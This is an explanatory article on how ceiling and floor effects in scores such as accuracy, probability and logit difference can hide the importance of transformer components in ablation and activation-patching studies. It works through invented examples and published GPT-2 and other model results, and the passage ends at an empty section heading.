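# Ceiling and floor effects when measuring the importance of neural network components by ablation

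## What an ablation measures, and what ceiling and floor effects are

Ablation tests which parts of a trained neural network matter for a task. A researcher replaces one component's output with an uninformative value such as zero, runs the network again and compares the new score with the old one. A component is any part that can be removed separately, such as an attention head, a layer, a single neuron or a connection between two parts. A big drop in the score counts as evidence that the component matters. However, the score may barely move even when a component contributes a great deal, if the intact network scores close to the maximum or the damaged one scores close to the minimum. Statisticians call the first case a ceiling effect and the second a floor effect.

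In an invented example, a language model answers 99% of the 1,000 items on a test correctly. It still scores 99% with attention head A removed, and scores 98% with head B removed. Someone reports that neither head matters.

Perhaps neither head does anything for this task. But the results would look the same if head A supplied half of the network's confidence in every answer and the other half was enough to keep the right answer on top. They would also look the same if another head did the same job as A, if later layers made up for the loss during the run (self-repair), or if the value put in A's place still carried the information that A normally supplies. B's single point is not obviously small either, since removing B doubled the errors from 10 to 20. The data alone don't settle whether "one point lost" or "twice as many errors" is the better description, because that depends on the measuring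 scale.

### How components add up to an answer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its MLP layers process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that suits ablation. Every head and every MLP layer reads from a shared running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. By the last layer, the residual stream is the vector for the original token plus the outputs of all the components. A final matrix turns that sum into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

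The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The token with the largest logit is the network's answer. A component's direct contribution to a logit is added to those of the other components, apart from a rescaling step just before the final matrix.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each component's output by a gate just before the output enters the residual stream. The gate is 1 in normal running and 0 under ablation, and the trained weights stay the same. Setting the gate to 0 removes the component's direct contribution to the logits. It also removes the component's output from the residual stream that every later component reads, so those components may compute something different. The measured effect is the total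 of these two effects, which can have opposite signs.

The gate has to be in the right place, because no choice of score can correct for removing the wrong thing. In GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, the outputs of one layer's heads sit side by side until a projection matrix mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output but does not fully remove any head's. On a copying task with GPT-2 small, the effects this code gave for the 144 heads had almost no correlation with those from a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the top five heads had no head in common.

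### The indirect object identification task

A small task called indirect object identification recurs in this literature. The prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task as a test bed for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, a subset of the model's components that they claimed carries it out. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the right name.

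### The ablation effect and the scores behind it

For any score S and component c, the ablation effect is the intact score minus the score after ablation:

E(c) = S(intact) − S(c ablated)

A positive effect means the network did better with the component than without it. Some papers use the loss instead, where lower is better, so their signs are reversed.

The result of an ablation therefore depends on the score S. The table defines the five usual scores and gives their values for an invented network with a vocabulary of three tokens. The network's logits are 6 for "Mary", 3 for "them" and 2 for "John". A head H adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and no other component depends on H.

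| Score | Definition | Intact | H ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of items on which the correct answer has the largest logit | 1 | 1 | none |
| Probability | softmax value of the correct answer | 0.94 | 0.67 | falls by 0.27 |
| Log-probability | natural logarithm of that probability, in nats; at most zero | −0.07 | −0.41 | falls by 0.34 |
| Logit difference | logit of the correct answer minus that of one chosen wrong answer (here "John") | 4 | 2 | falls by 2 |
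| KL divergence | Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)), with P the intact network's probabilities and Q the ablated one's | 0 | 0.21 | rises by 0.21 |

Accuracy does not change because it depends only on whether the margin is positive. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, which here belongs to "them". It fell from 3 to 1, so the answer still counts as correct.

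Unlike the other metrics, KL divergence doesn't depend on which answer is correct. For that reason, *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, used it alongside the change in loss. The change in loss measures how useful a head is, while the divergence measures how much the head alters the output, whether that helps or hurts.

In real networks too, whether a model is near a ceiling depends on the score, even before ablation. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. This figure is probably lower because the right name has to beat every other token and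 not just the other name, though the prompts may differ as well.

### Patching: noising and denoising

Ablation replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with something uninformative. Activation patching replaces it with the activation that the same component had on a *different* input. The experimenter needs a clean prompt, such as the sentence about John and Mary above, and a corrupted prompt that calls for another answer, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave".

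*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising means running the clean prompt, replacing a component's activation with the one from the corrupted run, and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising means running the corrupted prompt, replacing a component's activation with the one from the clean run, and checking whether the behaviour returns. The usual interpretation is that breaking the behaviour tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring it tests whether the component is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same interpretation for ablation and clean-to-corrupted patching, respectively.

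Noising and denoising can identify different heads as important. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one at a time has no effect, because the other still produces the answer, while denoising either one restores it. If the answer needs both heads, noising either one prevents it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, work in the denoising direction and put the logit difference (LD) on a common scale:

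(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of zero means the patch restored nothing, and a value of one means it restored everything. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), for example, still uses this formula. Ceiling effects are the first concern with noising because it starts from a high score, while denoising starts from a low score and is subject to floor effects.

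### Ceiling and floor effects

The terms come from the study of tests and questionnaires. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor*, say that ceiling and floor effects occur when a scale is too easy or too hard, so that a substantial proportion of people get the maximum or minimum score. The effects are common. Wang and Li cite a survey of memory tests that found ceiling effects in at least a quarter of the word-list tasks with 9 to 15 items. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* explains that the effects are harmful because scores bunch together near the limit and the measure becomes insensitive to changes in the latent variable, the underlying quantity being measured.

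Health researchers often use a rule of thumb for ceiling and floor effects. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* counts an effect as present if more than 15% of patients have the lowest or highest possible score, because those patients can't be told apart and change in them can't be evaluated. The concern about change also applies to ablation, but the 15% rule doesn't as it stands. When each prompt is scored only as right or wrong, every score is at one limit or the other, so by this rule accuracy would have a ceiling effect, a floor effect, or both on every test.

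Ceilings are best known for hiding improvement, as when pupils with full marks can't show what another year of teaching did for them. They can also hide the losses an ablation causes, if the intact network was well above the level at which the score stops rising. Wang and Li give the example of top-coding, where the highest bracket in a survey question about income includes everything above some threshold. If the threshold is $200,000, a respondent whose income falls from $900,000 to $300,000 ticks the same box in both years. Similarly, if a network has a margin of 8 on some item, an ablation can reduce that margin by 6 and the item still counts as correct.

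Floor effects work the other way round. Zhang and Nanda encountered one when patching heads on the indirect object task, with probability as the score. After corruption, the correct name from the original prompt had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring the clean activation of a head that harms performance should lower that probability, but it can't fall by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below about −0.027. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, both counted from zero), one of the two known negative name movers, had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it. They found both when they used logit difference as the score, which has no such lower limit.

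In all these cases the limit comes from the instrument: the income, the margin or the harm exists, but the score doesn't reflect it. A limit can also come from the thing being measured, and then a finer instrument won't help because there is nothing more to measure. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses "ceiling" in this second sense. It is about probing, which means training a small model to predict some quantity from a network's activations, and its ceiling is how well that quantity can be predicted from the full input. In one of its cases the data lost information and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. A probe that scores 0.45 is mediocre against the first ceiling and nearly perfect against the second. The 49% on the indirect object task is probably partly a limit of this kind, since "John gave a bottle of milk to" can also continue with "the" or "his", and a good predictor has to give those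 words some probability.

The two sorts of limit can coincide. Huang gave GPT-2 small 200 additions of numbers from 1 to 20, and it got none of them right. Accuracy could not fall any further, but the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −7.44 nats, could, so accuracy's floor was a limit of the instrument. The model may also have had no arithmetic ability to lose. Guessing evenly among the 39 possible sums would give −3.66 nats, and GPT-2 small did much worse than that, perhaps partly because it put probability on tokens that aren't numbers. If an ablation pushes the log-probability down further, it has damaged something, but we can't safely conclude that it has damaged addition.

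### Three things called "baseline"

Papers on ablation use the word "baseline" for three different things, sometimes on the same page.

"Baseline" can mean the intact score, as in Huang's formula, which subtracts the ablated log-probability from the "baseline" one. It can also mean the value that replaces the component's output. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), for example, calls the component's average activation a "mean baseline". Zero, an average and an activation from another input are all common replacements, and they give different results. Or it can mean a comparison condition, another intervention that shows how large an effect to expect anyway. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares its top-scoring components with a "random baseline" of components of the same kind from the same layers.

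"Small compared with baseline" can therefore mean different things, depending on the baseline. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on the copying task and measured them again on fresh prompts, where removing one of them lowered the score by 0.412 nats on average. That drop is about half the size of the intact score of −0.83 nats, and about fourteen times the average drop of 0.029 nats from removing a randomly chosen head. Huang replaced activations with zeros, and using an average activation instead might have changed the 0.412 figure.

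## How accuracy hides a loss of confidence

An item counts as correct when its margin is positive, however large or small the margin is. Suppose a component adds c logits to the margin of every item, so that ablating it subtracts c from all of them. An item with margin m is correct before the ablation if m > 0 and after it if m > c. The loss of accuracy is therefore

A(intact) − A(ablated) = P(0 < m ≤ c)

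which is the share of items whose margin lay between 0 and c. Items with larger margins lose just as much but stay correct. Items with negative margins were already wrong. So the drop depends on how much the component contributes, but also on how many items happened to sit just above zero, and that number depends mostly on the rest of the network and on how hard the test is.

### An invented example

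Suppose the margins on a test are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, and a component adds 1 logit to each. If the mean margin is μ before ablation, ablating the component lowers accuracy from Φ(μ/1.5) to Φ((μ − 1)/1.5), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal population that lies less than x standard deviations above the mean. The table applies this to three tests.

| Test | Mean margin | Intact accuracy | Accuracy after ablation | Loss |
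|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 1.9 points |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 84.1% | 63.1% | 21 points |
| Very hard | −4 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.3 points |

The component contributes exactly 1 logit in every row, but measured by accuracy, it looks about eleven times as important on the moderate test as on the easy one. Removing it can lower accuracy by at most 26 points, which happens on a test where the intact network scores 63%.

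Accuracy also distorts comparisons between components on the same test. Suppose four components each add 1 logit on the easy test, and someone removes them one after another. The first removal lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, the second by 6.8, the third by 16.1 and the fourth by 24.8. The component that happens to be removed last looks thirteen times as important as the first, although both add 1 logit.

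On the very hard test the loss is tiny in points, but the number of right answers falls to about a ninth. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) contains a real case of this kind. The language model OLMo got 1.00% of items right on a synthetic task, and 0.25% after ablation of a candidate group of heads. That is a fourfold fall, which anyone looking for a loss of several points would pass over. (With so few right answers, sampling error is a worry too.)

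Besides assuming a normal distribution, the example also assumes that ablation subtracts the same amount from every item's margin. In a real network, a component's contribution varies between items and is negative for some, so removing it can turn wrong answers into right ones. If mᵢ is the margin on item i and cᵢ is the component's contribution to it, accuracy falls by the share of items with 0 < mᵢ ≤ cᵢ, which become wrong, minus the share with cᵢ < mᵢ ≤ 0, which become right. The two shares can cancel. Ablating a component that mainly supports items with large margins will also lower accuracy less than ablating one that supports items with small margins.

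The other simplification is to assume that the strongest rival stays the same. The invented network from the table of scores above has logits of 6 for "Mary", 3 for "them" and 2 for "John". If some component lowers the logit for "John" by 3, removing that component raises it to 5. The logit difference between the two names then falls by 3, from 4 to 1, but the margin falls by only 2, from 3 to 1, because the first 1 of the increase only brings "John" level with "them". If the component lowered the logit for "John" by only 1, removing it would not change the margin.

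*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) measured both margins and changed answers in an image classifier that sorts photos of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. For each of eight features of the network's internal representation, Sharma selected the 50 image patches where the feature was most active. Blurring the patch, one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, lowered the margin by 0.62 logits on average and changed the predicted family in 1.5% of cases. Blurring the 3 × 3 block around it lowered the margin by 4.9 logits and changed 22% of predictions. Blurring damages the input rather than a component, but the relation between margin and answer is the same.

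The share of predictions that blurring changes depends heavily on how large the margins were beforehand, as the results for two features show. One feature responds mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s. Blurring the larger block there reduced the margin by 5.7 logits and changed 4% of the predictions. Another responds mainly to flap track fairings, which are housings under the wing. The same blurring reduced the margin there by 6.3 logits but changed 54% of the predictions. Presumably the classifier was much surer of the 737s before blurring, though Sharma gives only the changes and not the intact margins.

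Sharma also ablated the features themselves, setting each one to zero across the whole image. The margin fell by 0.11 logits on average, and no predictions changed. Sharma concludes that no single feature was decisive. The small drop in margin is better evidence for this than the unchanged predictions, since a drop more than five times as large had changed only 1.5% of them. This was a small student project with hand-picked features, so its results are weak evidence about image classifiers in general.

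### Two GPT-2 models

In Huang's October 2026 study of GPT-2 small, accuracy was near the top of the scale on one task and near the bottom on another. In the copying task, each prompt is four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the right continuation is the fourth word. GPT-2 small ranked the right word first on 99.5% of the 200 prompts, but the word's average log-probability was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of only about 44%.

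Huang used half of the prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to measure the average drop from removing one of them, which was 0.412 nats. The rankings of all 144 heads from the two halves were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.974), and none of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched that drop. A drop of 0.412 nats multiplies a probability by 0.66, so a word with a typical probability of 44% falls to about 29% and can easily still be the network's first choice.

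Huang reports accuracy only for the intact network, so the loss of confidence hidden near the ceiling is inferred, not measured. Huang doesn't claim otherwise, and points out that accuracy near a ceiling still falls if the damage is large enough.

The evidence is better at the floor. GPT-2 small got every addition problem wrong. Huang found that the five heads' effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger than their effect on addition, which puts the effect on addition at about 0.27 nats. Removing one of these heads therefore made the correct sum about a quarter less probable on average, while accuracy stayed at zero.

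That subtraction was meant to test whether the heads are specific to copying, and they failed the test. Among random sets of five heads, 7.8% did at least as well (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger rerun, with 500 prompts per task, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads found using log-probability do hurt the model's predictions when removed, but they may not do any copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where heads may well contribute to almost everything the network does. Control tasks and control ablations are still needed with the more sensitive score.

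Huang repeated the study on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads. It also got no additions right, but its copying accuracy was 90.0%, which is not near the ceiling. In the invented model above, removing a component worth 1 logit lowers accuracy by about 2 points when the intact accuracy is 99.5% and by about 17 points when it is 90%. The two networks' average log-probabilities on copying were nevertheless close, at −0.83 and −0.96 nats. The selected heads had a larger effect on DistilGPT2 (0.586 nats, against 0.080 for random heads) and passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

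This evidence all comes from one author, two closely related small models and synthetic prompts, so we can't use it to estimate how often ablation studies have missed an effect because their scores were near a ceiling or floor.

### Larger models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, measured both accuracy and the logit difference after ablation. The study covers four tasks and three language models that use about a billion parameters per token (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). Xu selected groups of attention heads by where they attend and replaced their outputs with averages. In two of the twelve combinations of task and model, the logit difference fell substantially while accuracy hardly changed.

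One of them is OLMo on the greater-than task. The prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any later two-digit year counts as correct. OLMo got 99.6% of 500 prompts right. Xu removed the five heads that attend most strongly to the starting year. The logit difference, here the average logit of the later years minus that of the earlier ones, fell by 1.98 from about 5.0, while accuracy fell by 0.6 points, or three prompts. The margin model predicts this pattern for a network with a large margin, although the logit difference here is an average over many years and not the margin itself, which may have fallen by a different amount.

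Before ablation, Pythia had the same accuracy on the same prompts, 99.6%, and removing the five corresponding heads lowered it by 68.6 points. A large effect can therefore show even when the intact score is near the ceiling. But the score hides how far the margins can shrink before accuracy drops, since 99.6% is compatible with margins barely above zero and with margins that could lose several logits and stay positive.

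The other combination is OLMoE on indirect object identification. Xu removed five heads that attend to the repeated name ("John" in the usual example). The logit difference between the names fell from 3.95 to 0.95, which lowers the odds of "Mary" over "John" from about 52:1 to 2.6:1, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Removing five random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, though the drop varied a lot between draws. By accuracy alone, the selected heads would look less important than random ones.

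But OLMoE's intact accuracy was only 58.6%, which left plenty of room to rise or fall, so this isn't a ceiling effect on accuracy. On about 41% of the prompts, some other word, such as a function word, scored higher than both names. The more likely explanation is the changing rival. If the removed heads suppress "John", removing them raises its score, but the answer doesn't change until "John" passes whichever word was the strongest competitor.

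Xu concludes that top-1 accuracy is the wrong primary score for ablation studies, and suggests that larger or more redundant models implement some abilities by biasing the output distribution rather than by deciding the top answer. Reporting both accuracy and confidence is sound advice, but the suggestion about larger models doesn't follow from the data. If components' contributions simply add up and the correct answer leads by a wide margin, removing one component can lower confidence without changing the top answer in a network of any size.

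The choice of score also affects another of Xu's findings. Xu reports that on the greater-than task, OLMoE relies more on a group of eight heads that attend to the previous token than on the five heads that attend to the starting year. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the five. But removing the eight lowered the logit difference by 2.21, slightly less than the 2.33 for the five. The gap is small on both scores, but Xu's claim holds only for accuracy, which Xu advises against using.

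Xu finds that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of the indirect object prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. Different prompts are very unlikely to explain so large a gap, so something may have gone wrong in the GPT-2 evaluation. The billion-parameter models scored above 99% on the same comparison, so the problem may not affect them.

### Half the logit difference, few changed answers

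The most detailed numbers on how the two kinds of score relate come from activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched GPT-2 small on indirect object prompts, trying to make it give the repeated name instead of the right one. They used two scores. The fractional logit difference decrease is

1 − (LD patched / LD intact)

where LD is again the logit difference between the two names. The decrease is 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if the names end up level. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the network predicts the repeated name. The table gives both for five of their patches, each along a direction in the network's activations or on the whole residual stream.

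| What they patched | Fractional logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction, only the part that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, complete | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Optimised residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Between the first two rows, a further ten-point decrease in the logit difference changes about one percentage point more of the answers, compared with about ten between the third row and the last. A patch that removes nearly half of the logit difference lowers the typical odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but the right name still scores higher than the wrong one almost every time.

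Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch matters even with an interchange accuracy near zero, because three components with effects of that size would together reliably change the prediction. Their argument assumes that the effects add up. It also concerns patching, which inserts evidence for the wrong name, whereas ablation only removes evidence.

They call their MLP direction illusory because patching it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use for this purpose. Patching the whole MLP layer moved the logit difference by 8% the opposite way and changed no answers. The 46.7% is a real change in the output, but it isn't evidence that the MLP direction contributes to the intact network's answer.

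An ablation can also lower confidence without removing evidence. If it multiplies all logits by 0.8, the margins shrink by a fifth and the probabilities become less extreme, but the order of the answers stays the same on every item. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, therefore also recorded the rank of the correct class, which such rescaling can't change. They ablated blocks of an image classifier on 50,000 images. Removing one block raised the average probability of the correct class but lowered accuracy. For most blocks, the real ablation and a shuffled disturbance of the same size produced different log-probabilities but nearly the same ranks, so they attribute the differences to shifts in confidence.

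### Does it matter if the answers stay the same?

An engineer who wants a smaller network for sorting the same kind of photos has good reason to go by accuracy. People use a network for its answers, so one could argue that a component is unnecessary if removing it changes none of them, and that a fall in log-probability matters only to researchers. Graded scores also have the drawback that almost nothing would count as unimportant, because almost every component moves the logits a little.

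The objection holds for the engineer, who asks whether the network's present answers depend on the component while everything else stays in place. A researcher who wants to know how the network reaches its answers is asking how much of the evidence the component supplies. Huang makes a similar distinction about pruning, where a head that can be removed without harm may still have contributed to the task.

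A component's contribution to the evidence also matters in practice when conditions change. In the invented example, removing the component lowers accuracy by 1.9 points on the easy test and 21 on the moderate one, so an engineer who checked only easy items would underestimate the loss on harder ones. Accuracy can also drop unexpectedly when several components are removed together, even if removing any one of them alone is harmless. A loss of confidence can affect a model's output even when conditions stay the same, because language models often draw a word at random according to the probabilities instead of outputting their top answer. In the three-word network above, ablating head H leaves accuracy at 100% but raises the chance of drawing a wrong word from 6% to 33%.

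Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing a score to suit the stage of the research. In exploratory work, researchers patch components one at a time to find which ones take part in a task. Usually many components contribute and none is decisive, so a score with a threshold can make real contributors look irrelevant. It can also attribute the whole effect to the component that happens to move the answer across the threshold, as with the fourth removal in the invented example. For exploratory work they recommend continuous scores, and they trust the logit difference most, though it also has weaknesses.

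In confirmatory work, researchers test a proposed circuit by patching everything outside it at once and checking whether the network can still do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy can suit this purpose, since it is in some sense "the metric we care about". They also expect the choice of metric to matter less here, because the result should be close to a yes or no and all metrics should agree. But metrics can disagree near a ceiling. On the easy test, a circuit that reproduced only half of the average margin, with the same spread, would still get 91% of the items right.

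## Limits of probability, log-probability and logit difference

A graded score has no threshold for an answer to cross, but it can still have flat stretches where a large loss barely shows. The simplest case is a network that chooses between two answers. If d is the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one, the softmax gives the right answer the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

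With two possible answers, the probability p of the right one is a logistic function of their logit difference, which is an S-shaped curve. Its slope is p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The slope of log-probability is 1 − p, which approaches zero only as p approaches 1. When the right answer is very unlikely, that slope is almost 1, so each one-unit drop in the logit difference lowers the log-probability by nearly one nat.

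### One loss from three starting points

Suppose a component adds 2 logits to d, and someone removes it from three invented networks that start from different logit differences.

| Logit difference | Probability | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 99.33% to 95.26% | 4.1 points | 0.04 nats | 0.03 nats |
| 1 to −1 | 73.11% to 26.89% | 46 points | 1.00 nat | 0.46 nats |
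| −5 to −7 | 0.67% to 0.09% | 0.6 points | 1.99 nats | 0.008 nats |

The component contributes the same 2 logits in every row, but it looks eleven times as important in the second row as in the first when measured by probability, and 24 times when measured by log-probability. So probability has a ceiling and a floor, log-probability has a ceiling but no floor, and logit difference has neither. KL divergence from the intact output has no upper limit, but it is also small at both ends of the probability range. The slopes are the same for a full vocabulary if only the right answer's logit changes. Methods that estimate ablation effects from gradients depend on these slopes, so their estimates can also approach zero near a limit.

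Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They consider the logit difference a more natural unit because components add their outputs to the residual stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components contribute, but its effect on the probability depends on those contributions.

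*Distilled Circuits* (2025) gives measurements from near the ceiling. On a task of continuing sequences of numerals, GPT-2 had a mean logit difference of 6.12. A logit difference of x makes the right answer eˣ times as likely as the wrong one, so the typical odds were about 455 to 1. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit lowered the mean logit difference by 19%, to about 5.0. If those two answers were the only options, the probability of the right one would fall by only half a percentage point, from 99.8% to 99.3%.

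Log-probability would do no better there, but it reaches its ceiling at a different point from accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda write that log-probability stops rising meaningfully once the right answer is the network's top guess. Their example is GPT-2 medium completing "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", where log-probability levels off after layer 17 while the logit difference can keep growing. But the right answer can become the top guess well before log-probability reaches its ceiling. On the copying task that Huang used, GPT-2 small nearly always ranked the right word first, but typically gave it a probability of only about 0.44. The slope 1 − p is 0.56 at that point, so log-probability had plenty of room to fall.

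Huang measured an average drop of 0.412 nats for the selected heads, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.64 logits from that starting point. If the network had given the right word a probability of 99%, the same loss would have lowered the log-probability by only 0.009 nats. Huang therefore advises using a continuous score that is not near its own limits.

### Harmful heads near the floor

Zhang and Nanda missed the harmful head 11.10 in GPT-2 small because the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. To reach their cut-off, a head had to lower that probability to 0.003, a 90% reduction. Head 11.10 lowered it to about 0.008, a reduction of almost 75%, or roughly 1.3 logits.

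They then changed how they corrupted the prompt, which also changed the starting probability. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones (as in "Alice and Bob [...], Carol"), the right name from the original prompt had a probability of only 0.0005. They now missed both harmful heads when they used probability as the score, but still detected them with the logit difference. When they instead added random noise to the vector representing the repeated name, the right name had a probability of 0.13, and they detected both heads even with probability.

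Corrupting inputs with noise can also give misleading results. In the noisy runs, head 0.10 looked harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal workings, since it produces inputs unlike anything in training. They recommend replacing names instead of adding noise, and avoiding probability as the score.

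A third corruption replaced only the first two names and left the repeated one in place. Logit difference again revealed both harmful heads, but probability and KL divergence revealed neither. Zhang and Nanda do not explain why KL divergence failed to reveal them. The floor under probability can't be the reason, because the divergence from the clean run grows without limit as the right name's probability approaches zero.

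Dividing by a probability near the floor creates the opposite problem by inflating small changes. Zhang and Nanda tried Stolfo and colleagues' arithmetic score, which includes the change in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping one pair of numbers for another, that denominator was usually tiny, and the plots for the language model GPT-J showed extremely sharp peaks. This division turns a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 into 99, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 into only 1.

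Probability can also exaggerate the contrast between helpful components. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restored the MLP layers five at a time, at each token of the subject's name. Restoring them at the last token of the name had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The evidence for an earlier theory, that models recall facts at that last token, therefore looks much stronger when measured by probability. The experiment doesn't show which ratio is closer to the truth, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability produces overly sharp plots, because it magnifies effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere.

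### Objections to logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still describes it as the general recommendation. Logit difference has no ceiling or floor, but it isn't right for every purpose.

To use logit difference, the researcher has to choose a wrong answer to compare with the right one. On the indirect object task the other name is an obvious choice, but many tasks have no single obvious wrong answer, so some studies subtract an average logit instead. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which concerns models that state their confidence in words such as "highly likely", subtracts the mean logit of the nine other confidence classes. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right option's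 logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options, because a component may help by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

Averaging the logits of the wrong answers gives an unlikely answer as much weight as a likely one. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 6, one wrong answer has 5 and eight others have −10. If an ablation raises the logit of 5 to 7, the network changes its answer, but the difference between the right answer's logit and the average of the nine wrong ones falls by only 0.22.

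The logit difference needs care on tasks with many right answers. For the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda define it as the sum of the logits of the later years minus the sum for the earlier ones. A prompt with the year 1732 has 67 later years and 32 earlier ones, so a head that raises every year's logit by 1 would raise the logit difference by 35, even though it doesn't help distinguish later years from earlier ones. Using averages instead of sums, as Xu does, avoids this.

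The logit difference also ignores every answer except the right one and the chosen wrong one. On their factual prompts, GPT-2 XL had an average logit difference of 6.85, which corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 over the chosen wrong answer, but the right answer's average probability was only 49%. An ablation could push the right answer far down the model's ranking without changing the logit difference if the logits of both answers fell by the same amount.

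Whether this is a fault depends on the research question. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. It helps the network produce "Mary" after "John gave a bottle of milk to" but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John. They therefore don't want to count the head as part of the circuit for that choice, and logit difference leaves it out. Someone studying how the network knows that a name should come next would want to include the head, and would need another score.

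Heimersheim and Nanda worry most that, in denoising, damage to the network can look like recovery. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so its logit difference is negative, and any damage that makes all the network's predictions less confident moves that difference towards zero. In an invented example, the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the network so badly that all 50,000 tokens become equally likely. The difference is then 0, and on the usual scale the patch has restored (0 + 4) / (4 + 4), or half, of the behaviour. The log-probability of the right answer would reveal the damage. If that answer had a probability of 0.01 before the patch, its log-probability would fall from −4.6 to −10.8 nats. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

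Finally, contributions to the logit difference add up only approximately. Just before the final matrix, most transformers apply layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose a component adds nothing to a logit difference of 4 but accounts for much of the stream's size. If ablating it shrinks the stream by a fifth, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains by a quarter. The logit difference rises from 4 to 5, and the component looks harmful. If the ablated component is helpful, the same rescaling can offset part of the fall in the logit difference.

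In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model with a small loss in prediction quality. Researchers can then calculate a component's direct contribution to the logits exactly. But attribution patching, a quick gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching, did not become significantly more accurate, so normalisation is probably not the main source of its errors. Even without normalisation, a component can change what later components compute, and those indirect effects are not guaranteed to be additive.

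### Reasons to keep probabilities

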